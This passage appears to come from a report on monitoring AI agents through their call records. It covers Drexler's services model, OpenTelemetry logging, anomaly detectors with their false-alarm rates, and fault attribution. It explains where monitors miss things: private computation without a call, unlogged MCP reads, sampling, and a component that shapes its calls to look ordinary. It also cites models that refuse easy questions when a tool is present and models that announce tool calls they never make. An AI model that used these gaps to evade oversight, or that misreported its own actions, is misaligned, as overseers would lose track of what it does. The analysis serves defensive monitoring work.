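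Larger models differ just as much from one another. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models school-level maths problems and counted each model's tool calls on the problems it could usually solve alone. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per problem, so it used no tool on at least nine in ten. Gemini 3 made 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98. On problems that the models usually got wrong unaided, the rates rose only to 0.20 for GPT-5.2 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.

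*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that calculator use on one set of word problems with large numbers ranged from 5 per cent of problems for Mistral Small 3.1 to 97 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama model got only 2 per cent of the problems right. With its calls capped at 20 per cent of the problems, it got 14 per cent right, so a record full of calls can come from a model that uses the results badly. In a different task, describing people and things, GPT-5.5 could search the web. It searched for 32 per cent of them and scored 0.85, the same as with no search. If it had chosen perfectly when to search, it would have scored 0.94 with only slightly more searches.

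Instructions can change these habits, but not precisely. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks by default. Telling models that tools were expensive led several of them to make fewer calls even on hard tasks, where they needed the tools. Asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. It often wrote that it was going to call a tool but never produced a valid call, so an observer who relied on its text would have recorded calls that did not happen.

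A model may also appear to lack a capability just because a tool is present. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with ten tools, including a currency converter, on easy questions that were related to a tool but didn't need it, such as the currency code for the euro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4 per cent correctly with no tool available and 23.4 per cent with one, although it called the tool in only 7.8 per cent of cases. It often replied that it could only do what the tool did. Adding one sentence of instruction raised its score to 64.4 per cent. The model had the knowledge throughout, so a model's refusal to do something without a tool is poor evidence that it can't.

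Commercial incentives mostly work against Drexler's condition. Tool calls add fees and delays, while a capability already in the weights costs companies nothing extra to keep. Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made calls more frequent as training went on. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7 per cent in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the model's internal state and used the result to start the model's reply with a sentence for or against using a tool. This cut calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent. Both methods can save money, but they also mean that more of the work happens where the call record cannot show it.

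### What a missing call to the converter shows

If the expense assistant's planner is a general model, it can multiply and has probably learned roughly what a Swiss franc was worth when its training ended. It lacks the exact rate for the date of a recent receipt, but it seldom needs it. Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for meals above 100 euros. A planner that reads a dinner receipt for 140 francs can estimate that the meal is over the limit and file it under "conference costs" before anything calls the converter. The planner may therefore have converted an amount even if there was no call to the converter.

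The designers can still make sure that the payment depends on the converter by having ordinary software copy the converter's result straight into the draft payment. The planner's own estimate then cannot affect the amount. This makes the conversion behind the payment visible, but not any conversion the planner does itself when choosing a category.

They could look for private conversions by changing the outside resource, as Jacovi and colleagues did with their table. On a set of trial claims, the converter would return rates wrong by a few per cent, enough to move some meals across the 100-euro limit. If the planner receives the converted amount before it chooses a category, its choices should match the false amount. Choices that still match the true amount would show that the planner is doing its own conversion. The error has to be small because a planner that can estimate the rate may detect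 and correct a large one.

A missing call to the calendar lookup is much more informative. The planner can't have learned from general training who accepted an invitation to last Tuesday's dinner. If it never called the lookup and its note still gives the right number of absent guests, the number came from another input, such as the employee's typed line, or from a lucky guess. Calls therefore reveal more about what a general model is doing when the tool holds private data, or is the only way to carry out an action such as drafting a payment, than when it supplies a skill the model already has.

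## Recording and monitoring which components are called

In section 9.7 of his report, Drexler gives the example of a food-production system that ordinarily calls food services. If it calls a service for synthesising neurotoxins, that should raise a warning. He suggests that an operator limit which services the system can reach, and therefore what it can do, or leave them open and watch which ones it consults before it acts. Both measures depend on different kinds of task producing different calls.

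### Why calls reveal the task

In section 39, Drexler describes a map that matches tasks to services. Every task and every service has a position on it, given by a vector, and similar ones lie close together. A task's position reflects the kind of work (vision, planning, language), the subject, the output it needs, and conditions such as speed. A system with a task to hand out looks for the nearest services. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

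cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

which is 1 when the vectors for task t and service s point in the same direction. Two unrelated vectors with many entries nearly always score close to 0, so a clearly positive value means that the task and the service are related. Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers the tasks it can perform. A narrow service is a small tile, a general one is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet.

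A large job consists of subtasks at different places on the map, and these places together form the job's footprint. Feeding a city and poisoning it share many subtasks, such as buying flour and scheduling lorries, but only poisoning it requires a toxin.

The map could also help an observer interpret calls to unfamiliar services. If a log showed only a name like "batch service 7", the service's position among those for chemical synthesis would suggest what it does. Drexler cites software from 2017 that found the 100 nearest of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, so looking up positions is quick. However, he offers the map mainly as a way of thinking, and argues that it holds up even if systems match tasks to services by other means. In most current agents, the language model instead reads short descriptions of the available tools and picks one.

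How much a single call reveals depends on how much more often one task makes it than another. If an observer is deciding between task A and task B, a call to component c multiplies the odds on A by

P(c | A) / P(c | B)

Suppose one expense claim in five is foreign, so the odds that a given claim is foreign are 1 to 4. The planner calls the currency converter on 95 per cent of foreign claims and, by mistake, on 1 per cent of domestic ones. A call to the converter therefore raises the odds to 95 to 4, a probability of 96 per cent. A call to the message writer does not change the odds, because it handles every claim.

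### What the record has to contain

To use footprints, an observer needs a call record detailed enough to reconstruct the run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for records of running software, provides standard names for much of this information in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It calls the record of one operation a span and the linked spans of a whole job a trace. The table compares eight fields that a usable record needs with what the conventions offer.

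| Field | Question it answers | Place in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Which component made the call? | Name of the component in the parent span |
| Callee | Which component did it call? | `gen_ai.tool.name` or `gen_ai.agent.name` |
| Parent call | Which earlier call led to this one? | Link to the parent span |
| Time | When did the call start and end? | Start and end of the span |
| Input | What did the callee receive? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, optional |
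| Output | What did it return? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, optional |
| Version | Which version of the component ran? | `gen_ai.agent.version` and the model's name |
| Permission | Who allowed the call, and within what limits? | None |

The order of events is not a reliable substitute for recording the parent call, though it can look like one. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, draws an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B comes after A in the trace. This is correct if each agent hands its work to the next. In the expense assistant, the same rule would draw an arrow from the currency converter to the calendar lookup, although the planner called both and they never exchanged anything.

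The link to the parent is also easy to lose when a call passes from one program to another. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for such requests. The MCP documentation describes how a request can include a line called `traceparent`, with one number for the whole trace and another for the parent call. If the caller leaves this line out, the tool's records start a new trace, and somebody has to match the two traces by time.

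The conventions have no field for permission. The software company TinyFish points out that they identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. The expense company would have to add its own field, recording, for example, that a claim for 12 March permits one lookup of the claimant's calendar for that day. Without this field, the record of an unauthorised lookup in a colleague's calendar has the same form as the record of a permitted one.

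Recording inputs and outputs is optional because they may contain private data. OpenTelemetry marks message contents as "opt-in", so a company that accepts the defaults gets a record of which components ran and for how long, but not of what passed between them.

Someone also has to make sure the record is complete. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, warns that automatic recording picks up web requests and database queries but not MCP tool calls, which developers have to instrument by hand. If they forget one, it won't appear in the record. It is safer for the software that carries the calls to write the record, and the planner should have no part in writing it.

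Logging only tool calls would miss some MCP traffic. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists 25 methods, and one of them, `resources/read`, lets an agent read a file or a database without calling a tool.

Companies that use traces to find faults often keep only a sample of the traces. A sample is enough to find common faults but not rare misuse. If a company keeps 1 per cent of its traces at random, and ten runs in a year involve misuse, there is a 90 per cent chance that it has kept none of those ten traces.

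The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Version 1.39 added MCP fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. In the meantime, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software not to change the version they use by default. Two components in the same system may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a monitor that checks for only one name will miss calls recorded under the other.

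### One expense claim as a tree

An employee claims expenses for a dinner for six in Zurich that two guests missed. To process the claim, the system has to call both the currency converter and the calendar. The record of calls is a tree, with each call indented under its parent. The tree leaves out the planner's requests to its language model.

```
invoke_agent expense planner, v12         09:14:02 – 09:14:19
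├── tools/call receipt reader, v3         09:14:03 – 09:14:05
├── tools/call currency converter, v8     09:14:06 – 09:14:06
├── tools/call calendar lookup, v2        09:14:07 – 09:14:07
├── tools/call policy checker, v5         09:14:09 – 09:14:13
│   └── chat general model, June          09:14:09 – 09:14:13
├── tools/call payment drafter, v4        09:14:14 – 09:14:14
└── tools/call message writer, v5         09:14:15 – 09:14:18
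    └── chat general model, June          09:14:15 – 09:14:18
```

Standard names for calling an agent, a tool and a language model are "invoke_agent", "tools/call" and "chat". In the remaining fields for the policy checker's line, the caller is the planner, the input is the category, amount, date and note, the output is "approved", and the permission is the employee's submission of this claim.

The same general model appears twice. Without the parent calls, its two lines would be identical, and an observer couldn't tell that the model judged the claim in one and wrote an email in the other. The versions matter because a new version of a component can change the footprint. If version 13 of the planner starts to check the calendar before it converts the currency, every foreign claim of this kind will leave a different footprint, and the observer will need the version number to know that the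 difference comes from the planner rather than the claims.

### The European duty to keep logs

Some systems will be legally required to keep such records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring once it is in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months.

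*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other high-risk systems, it states only what the logs are for, so a company might comply while recording less than the eight fields above. The expense assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but it could if the company used it to evaluate employees' behaviour, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

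### Lists of permitted calls

The simplest way to use a call record is to compare it with a list of the components that each task may call. A domestic expense claim needs the receipt reader, the policy checker, the payment drafter and the message writer, and a claim with a note also needs the calendar lookup. If the planner tries to call anything else, the software can refuse the call. This is Drexler's first measure, restricting which part of the map a system can reach. Anyone can check the reason for a refusal by looking for the component on the list.

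The software must identify the task before it can choose a list. It should use the form that the employee submitted, because a planner that classifies its own task also determines which limits apply to it.

A plain list also doesn't restrict the order or number of calls, so a run that consults the calendar forty times passes if the calendar is on the list. The designers can add conditions, for example that the payment drafter may run only after the policy checker has approved the claim. This is manageable with six components but would be much harder for a biomedical agent like Biomni, which has more than three hundred resources and gets questions that nobody wrote a list for.

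Broad rules about suspicious patterns can do badly. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that depart from their task, tested a set of pattern rules that caught 86 per cent of the bad runs but also flagged 78 per cent of the ordinary ones.

### Comparing short sequences with a normal profile

An observer can learn from past runs which calls normally follow which, instead of writing rules. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced this method to detect break-ins to ordinary programs, such as the mail server sendmail. The method used only a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. It ignored the details of each request, such as the file's name.

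1. Record the calls that the program makes during normal use.
2. For each call, note which calls come next, which come two places later, and so on up to k places. All the pairs together are the normal profile.
3. Record a new run and list its pairs in the same way.
4. Count the pairs that are not in the profile. Divide by the total number of pairs, which for a run of L calls is k(L − (k+1)/2).

A high share of unfamiliar pairs means the run departs from normal use. The method doesn't need examples of attacks or an understanding of the program.

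Suppose the expense company builds its profile with k = 2 from four kinds of run. A domestic claim goes through the receipt reader, the policy checker, the payment drafter and the message writer, in that order. A foreign claim also goes through the converter right after the receipt reader, and a domestic claim with a note goes through the calendar lookup at the same point. A refused domestic claim skips the payment drafter.

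| After a call to | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reader | Policy checker, converter, calendar lookup | Payment drafter, policy checker, message writer |
| Currency converter | Policy checker | Payment drafter |
| Calendar lookup | Policy checker | Payment drafter |
| Policy checker | Payment drafter, message writer | Message writer |
| Payment drafter | Message writer | |

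Now the planner handles a claim by calling the receipt reader, the payment drafter and the message writer, which drafts a payment without any policy check. One of the run's three pairs, the payment drafter straight after the receipt reader, is not in the profile, so the score is 33 per cent.

The dinner in Zurich has six calls and nine pairs. Three of the pairs are new, because the profile contains no claim that needed both the converter and the calendar. The score is again 33 per cent, the same as for the other run, although a person looking at both runs can tell at once which one matters.

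The company can add the Zurich claim to the profile, and the next one like it will score zero. But each addition makes the profile more permissive, because it accepts the new pairs in every later run. This is probably a bigger problem for AI agents than it was for sendmail. An ordinary program follows routes its programmers wrote down, but a language model may do the same job in a different order each time. The profile therefore needs many more runs before normal work stops producing new pairs.

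### Models that learn from whole runs

Researchers have since trained detectors on graphs of complete runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each tool call as a point. Lines join consecutive calls, as well as any two calls where text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments. The lines based on matching text are a rough substitute for source labels, but they miss information that the agent has rephrased. A neural network then learns to sort the graphs into ordinary and attacked runs.

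The main data set has 605 ordinary runs and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks that involve calendars, files, databases and web searches. Each attack changed a tool's input, its output, or both. Zavrak measures success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for one of the network designs.

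| What the detector receives | Tasks also seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a code number for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| The text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The first row is good evidence for Drexler's idea but also shows its limits. Zavrak attributes the large gap to memorised tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could identify the task from its calls and predict an attack if runs of that task had usually been attacked. This did not help on new tasks, where the detector did only a little better than guessing. Footprints apparently identified the task well enough to spoil the experiment, although Zavrak did not test task recognition directly.

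The low score on new tasks doesn't count heavily against the neurotoxin example, in which the system takes up a different task and needs different services for it. Zavrak's attacks mostly changed the contents of the calls and not the choice of tools, so the footprint showed little sign of them. A company should expect call names to help it detect a change of task but to be almost no help in detecting changed contents. The OpenTelemetry conventions leave the recording of contents off by default, so many companies will have records like those in the table's first row.

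The graph itself added little. A network that received the same text without the lines between calls scored 0.896, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. Detection depended more on how much the attacker had changed. In one test, the graph detector caught 87 per cent of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37 per cent of those that altered arguments alone, where a change such as replacing one file name with another hardly affects the text.

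As Zavrak acknowledges, the detector may partly have learned to recognise one language model's style of writing, which would make these scores too high. All the attacked runs came from that model, while the ordinary runs came from eight models.

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) reports much poorer results for a model trained on traces, in a test of only 30 workflows. The model identified 9 of 15 malicious workflows, but also classed 10 of 15 harmless ones as attacks. One of these queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model labelled this data theft. A workflow that read a system's password file and sent a request to an attacker's website got only the milder rating "suspicious". The training data consisted mostly of attacks, so the model had learned to treat any series of several steps as a probable attack.

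A general language model can also judge the record. In the *StepShield* tests, such a judge did far better than the pattern rules. The table gives percentages from the three studies.

| Detector | Bad runs caught | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules, *StepShield* | 86 | 78 |
| Language model as judge, *StepShield* | 95.4 | 5.6 |
| Model trained on traces, *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* | 60 | 66.7 |
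| Decision trees on call contents, main data set, Zavrak | 92.7 | 7.1 |
| The same, second data set, Zavrak | 64.3 | 27.4 |

Zavrak's second data set contains about a thousand hand-checked runs with 2,084 different tools. Most runs have only two or three calls, which gives a detector little information. Each method Zavrak tried on it flagged between 21 and 31 per cent of the ordinary runs.

Other systems combine learning with explicit checks. *TraceAegis* (2025) finds groups of calls that recur in normal runs, learns the conditions they usually meet, and checks new runs against those conditions. Zavrak cites an F1 score above 0.94 out of 1 for it. F1 combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each setting, so the result may not carry over to an assistant that handles many kinds of work.

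Zavrak's detector checks a run only after it has finished. That would work for the expense assistant, because a person releases each payment and can wait for the result. But an agent that sends emails can't take them back, so a check after the run is too late to stop them. *TrajAD* (2026) checks periodically during the run and stops the agent before its next step if it finds an anomaly, such as an invented tool input, an endless loop or a redundant action. An early check has less of the run to examine, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work.

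### Ten bad runs in a million

A detector can be almost useless even if it flags only a small percentage of ordinary runs, because there are so many ordinary runs. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a year, ten of them bad. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of bad runs and flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary ones, which is far better than anything in the table above. It would flag nine bad runs and about 1,000 ordinary ones.

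true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in 112 is true. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding nine bad runs takes roughly 168 hours, or four working weeks. That may be worthwhile if a bad run means poisoned food, but it probably isn't for padded expense claims. Staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the true one too.

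*StepShield* includes the same calculation for its language-model judge and reports that 60 per cent of the alarms are true "even at realistic base rates". The base rate used is 8.1 per cent, the share of bad runs in the test set. One bad run in twelve would be a very high rate of misuse for a system in daily use. If ten runs in a million were bad, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms per million runs, and roughly one alarm in 5,900 would be true. Zavrak's main data set is even further from normal conditions, since 86 per cent of its runs were attacks.

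For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could flag no more than about nine ordinary runs in a million. Operators can get closer to this by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but they will then miss more bad runs. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, leaves this trade-off to its users.

A second check on the flagged runs can help more. If it also catches 90 per cent of bad runs, flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it leaves about eight true alarms and ten false ones. Independence is hard to achieve, because any method that works from the order of calls would rate the Zurich dinner as unusual. The second check should therefore use different information, such as the receipt or the text of the note.

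False alarms are less of a problem in the neurotoxin example. A rule that flags one specific call can have a very low rate of false alarms because ordinary runs have almost no reason to make that call. Suppose one ordinary food-production run in 100,000 uses the synthesis service, perhaps to prepare a sample for a contamination test, and nine of the ten bad runs use it. The company then gets nine true alarms and ten false ones from a million runs. Such a rule finds only the misuse that somebody thought of in advance. A general search for anything unusual covers more but produces a hundred times as many false alarms.

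### Calls that say little about purpose

The neurotoxin rule works because the service does one thing, but many agents mostly use components that can do nearly everything. A shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives, can sort a folder or delete it, and a web browser can open a recipe or a bank account. For such a component, P(c | A) and P(c | B) are almost equal for most pairs of tasks A and B, so the call hardly changes the odds of one task against the other.

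The observer can recover some of the detail by also recording what the called component does. For a shell, the operating system can record the programs it starts, along with the system calls that Forrest and colleagues used. For a browser, the observer can record the web addresses it visits. For a general language model, the only further detail to record is the text that goes in and comes out, so the observer has to read messages after all, with the difficulties that free text brings. When a planner can do a task itself, there may be no call to record.

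Unusual work also looks like misuse. The harmless report that a detector took for theft did move data from a database into an email. The food company's first contamination test will call services that the company has never called before. People buy general agents partly for jobs that come up only once, so the monitor will raise the most alarms about the work for which the agent is most useful. An observer can reduce the problem by checking with the person who set the task, if the record shows who that was.

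Components that first appear during a run have no profile. Drexler suggests that when no existing service covers a task, another service may be able to build one on demand, with slower and more expensive services as a fallback for harder cases. Current agents already do something similar when they write a short program and run it. MCP also has a standard notification for changes to the list of available tools. A sequence detector has no earlier calls to a new component to compare against, so it will flag every call to it, or none if its designers set it to skip unknown names.

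It is safer to judge the new component by what it calls than by its position on the map, because whoever computes that position probably relies on a description written by the component's maker. If the planner writes a program to add up receipts, the program can affect the outside world only through other components. The parent-call field lets the software hold the program to the planner's own list of permitted calls. A program that starts calling the payment drafter will show up under the planner that wrote it, even if nobody knows what the program was for.

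The detection rates above all come from runs in which nobody chose the calls with the monitor in mind, but a component may make its calls look ordinary. Shah accepted a similar limit in 2019, in an exchange about Ngo's criticisms of Drexler's report. He agreed that services would become dangerous if they pursued long-term goals. People could still watch which services each task called and restrict the information going into them, he wrote, but "the adversarial optimization danger is certainly present". He thought Drexler would broadly agree but wasn't sure. If Shah is right, a company can't use a detector's success on ordinary mistakes, or on attacks by outsiders, to estimate how often the detector would catch a component working against it.

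## Explaining the whole system from the records of its parts

An employee claims a hotel bill of 120 euros. The company allows 180 euros a night, but the expense assistant refuses the claim as over the limit. The call record is complete, and every message in it is valid. According to the record, the receipt reader returned an amount of 12,000, ordinary software copied this number into the policy checker's form, the checker refused the claim, and the message writer drafted an email to the employee.

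The amount field accepts any whole number from 1 to 100,000. The receipt reader's developers meant it to hold cents, so to them 12,000 means 120 euros. The policy checker's developers assumed it held euros.

Someone investigating the refusal may want to know what happened, which step caused the result, and what would have happened if that step had gone differently. The call record shows only what happened and in what order, and an earlier event need not have caused a later one. For example, the record shows that the planner read the employee's typed line before it called the checker, but not whether the line made any difference.

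### Changing a step and running the rest again

Engineers can test for a cause by changing one step and rerunning everything after it. If they replace 12,000 with 120 in the reader's message, the checker approves the claim, so the message was a cause of the refusal. But the checker also approves the claim if they leave the message alone and make the checker divide by 100.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this kind of test into a definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, let τ be the failed run, and let τ′ be the same run except that one component acts correctly at one step and the later steps adjust to the correction. The mistake at that step is a decisive error if

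Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest. In the hotel claim, that would be the reader's message, although the reader did exactly what its developers wanted. The real fault is that nobody specified a unit for the channel, and their rule can only pick out components, so it can't identify this kind of fault. The definition also depends on how well we assume the other components act after the correction.

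Reruns are less conclusive when components behave partly at random, as language models usually do. If the checker wrongly refuses one claim in ten by chance, a rerun will probably succeed even if the engineers change nothing. They have to run the system many times with and without their change and compare the failure rates. They also need the original versions of the components and saved copies of what the tools returned, since the calendar may have changed.

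### When explaining the parts explains the whole

Engineers who know enough about each part of a system can work out, without rerunning it, what would have happened if something had been different. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions for this in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. They represent an AI model as a diagram in which boxes stand for processes and lines for the variables that pass between them.

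A diagram explains little without an interpretation of its boxes and lines, since anyone can draw a neural network this way, neuron by neuron, without understanding it. Tull and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretation. An abstract interpretation gives a line a name, such as "amount". A concrete interpretation specifies what the line's values mean, for example that 12,000 stands for 120 euros. The developers of the reader and the checker agreed on the name but not on what the values meant.

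Once engineers write down what each component does with the actual numbers, they can substitute one statement into the other:

reader(photo of a bill for x euros) = 100x

checker(hotel, n) = refuse if n > 180

checker(hotel, reader(photo)) = refuse if 100x > 180, that is, if x > 1.80

The assistant will therefore refuse every hotel bill above 1.80 euros. This explains the refusal and predicts what will happen to other claims, without anyone having to look inside a neural network. If each component's developers had tested it using their own unit, the tests would not have revealed the fault.

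Tull and colleagues call this kind of argument a rewrite explanation. They regard it as the most speculative of their proposals and say that it has yet to be shown to work in practice. The main obstacle for a system like the expense assistant is getting the equations. For ordinary software, a programmer can get them from the code. For an opaque component, engineers have to rely on tests or train the component to satisfy an equation, and either way the equation will probably hold only approximately.

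Approximate equations still give some guarantee. If the statement about component k fails on a share eₖ of claims, the combined statement holds for at least

1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

of them, even if the components tend to fail on the same claims. Suppose the reader gets 98 per cent of amounts right and the checker applies the limit correctly to 99 per cent of forms. Together they are right on at least 97 per cent of claims. With ten components that each fail on 2 per cent, the guarantee falls to 80 per cent. The error rates must also come from the inputs that the components receive in the working system. If the checker scored 99 per cent on forms that people had filled in with euros, that score is no guide to its performance on cents.

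### Making a recorded step the only route to the answer

A written reason in the record may have had no effect on the result. A policy checker that reads the whole company handbook and writes "refused under rule 14" may have refused the claim for some other reason. The philosopher David Chalmers cites evidence in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the reasoning a language model writes out before an answer often misstates the reasons for that answer.

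Designers can make the written step matter by splitting the work between two components. A selector reads the claim and the handbook and picks three rules. A decider with no memory of the selector's work then receives only the claim's fields and those three rules, and gives the verdict. Information from the rest of the handbook can reach the verdict only through the selector's choice. Engineers reason the same way with source labels, and Tull and colleagues call this a no-influence argument. The ordinary neural networks they discuss rarely allow such arguments, because nearly everything in them connects to everything else.

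The decider could still apply a typical limit that it learned in training. Engineers can check for this by changing the rules it receives, just as they can test the planner with false exchange rates.

| Change to the decider's input | Expected verdict on a 120-euro hotel bill | Possible reason for a different verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve | The decider misapplies the rule |
| Lower the limit in the rule from 180 to 100 euros | Refuse | It uses a limit learned in training |
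| Remove the hotel rule | No verdict, since no rule applies | It uses a rule learned in training |
| Add a rule about parking | Approve | Irrelevant text affects it |

If the decider passes these tests on many claims, the company has good evidence that the recorded rules determine the decider's verdicts. The tests do not show why the selector picked those rules. It may in effect settle on a verdict and then choose rules that lead to it. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three of the handbook's 200 rules, so the choice can carry about 20 bits of information, and a yes or no takes only one. Dividing the work also means that if the selector misses an exception, the decider can't take it into account, though the omission is visible in the record.

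Changing an intermediate message can also separate the effects of two routes to the same result. Suppose an employee changes "dinner" to "client dinner" and the refusal becomes an approval. The typed line affects both the category and the free-text note, so either could have caused the approval. Engineers can set the category to "entertainment" directly and try different notes. If the checker approves every time, the new category is enough to explain the change. Tull and colleagues call this diagram surgery. Many methods for explaining AI change only the system's inputs, so they could not have separated the effect of the category from that of the note.

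Tull and colleagues also warn against treating an explanation of a system as an explanation of the world. In their example, adapted from earlier work, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved with two pets and a salary 5,000 pounds higher. This may be true of the bank's model, but buying pets won't make anyone more likely to repay. Similarly, an employee who learns that "client dinner" gets approved can type those words without having met a client.

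Van Clief and McDermott (2026), in *Interpretable Context Methodology*, describe a simple method that gives each stage of a job its own numbered folder. A single agent reads that stage's instructions and inputs and writes its result to a plain file, which a person can read and edit before the next stage begins. They recommend this method for jobs that run in a fixed order with human review at each step. They accept that conventional software for coordinating agents is better at error recovery, branching and parallel work.

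When the stages of a pipeline pass their results through files, a reviewer can read each result but can't see from the file how the agent produced it. A reviewer could open a file containing the amount 12,000 and see nothing wrong, so it is too strong to call such a pipeline "inherently interpretable" because it hides nothing. Editing the files is more useful than reading them, because a reviewer who changes 12,000 to 120 and runs the next stage has performed an intervention test. The test isolates the file's effect only if the next stage depends on nothing else from the earlier one. Loading only the current stage's files helps, but information can still bypass the file if the agent has the earlier stage in its conversation.

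### How well people and models find the fault

Engineers can't rerun every step of a long record, so they need some idea of where to look. Zhang and colleagues measured how hard this is using logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems. People designed the other one, Magentic-One, by hand. It is a general-purpose system with agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

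Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each case. They spent about 84 hours on 184 cases, or about 27 minutes per case, and were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. The benchmark's reference answers are therefore careful opinions about what a correction would have changed, and some may be wrong.

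The researchers then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two types of system and over tests with and without the correct solution to the original task.

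| Method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

Different methods work best for identifying the agent and the decisive step. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent, but it then located the step less often than a random guess would have. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in locating the step. At best, OpenAI's o1 located the step in 13.8 per cent of cases for Magentic-One.

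The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods identified the Magentic-One agent most often responsible for failures, even though they were frequently wrong about individual cases. The hotel fault would also be easier to see in aggregate. One refusal looks like any other, but a week of records would show the checker refusing nearly every hotel bill.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Its 148 traces, in OpenTelemetry's format, come from web research and from fixing software bugs. Expert annotators marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best of the eight language models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18 per cent of errors in the research traces and 5 per cent in the programming traces.

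Length was a large part of the difficulty. The programming traces averaged about 617,000 GPT-4.1 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process that set. Tull and colleagues argue that even a huge model built from understandable rules is as interpretable as a small one, since people can use a tool to trace its decisions. That may be true in principle, but these scores show that a readable record is of limited use without a reliable tool for reading it.

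*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same traces. Its system judges each model call or tool call separately, with some context from neighbouring steps, then makes a few further judgements about the whole run. The table gives its scores as percentages.

| Judge | Research: place | Research: place and type | Programming: place | Programming: place and type |
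|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 82.3 | 61.6 | 86.0 | 63.8 |

The two GPT-5.4 rows use the same model, so the improvement comes from how the system presents the record. Given the whole trace, GPT-5.4 could often identify the types of error but not their locations. The comparison slightly favours the whole-trace method, because GPT-5.4 skipped the 6 per cent of research traces and 23 per cent of programming traces that were too long.

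Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the system, which is one reason for caution. They define the scores for place, and for place and type, as the share of reported errors that match an annotation, so a judge that reports only the obvious errors can score well while missing many others. Some of TRAIL's annotations are also inconsistent. In one trace, a model kept sending malformed input to a page-scrolling tool, and the annotators blamed the tool's step twice and then the model's step twice. The hotel claim is similarly hard to place, because a fault in a channel does not clearly belong to either end.

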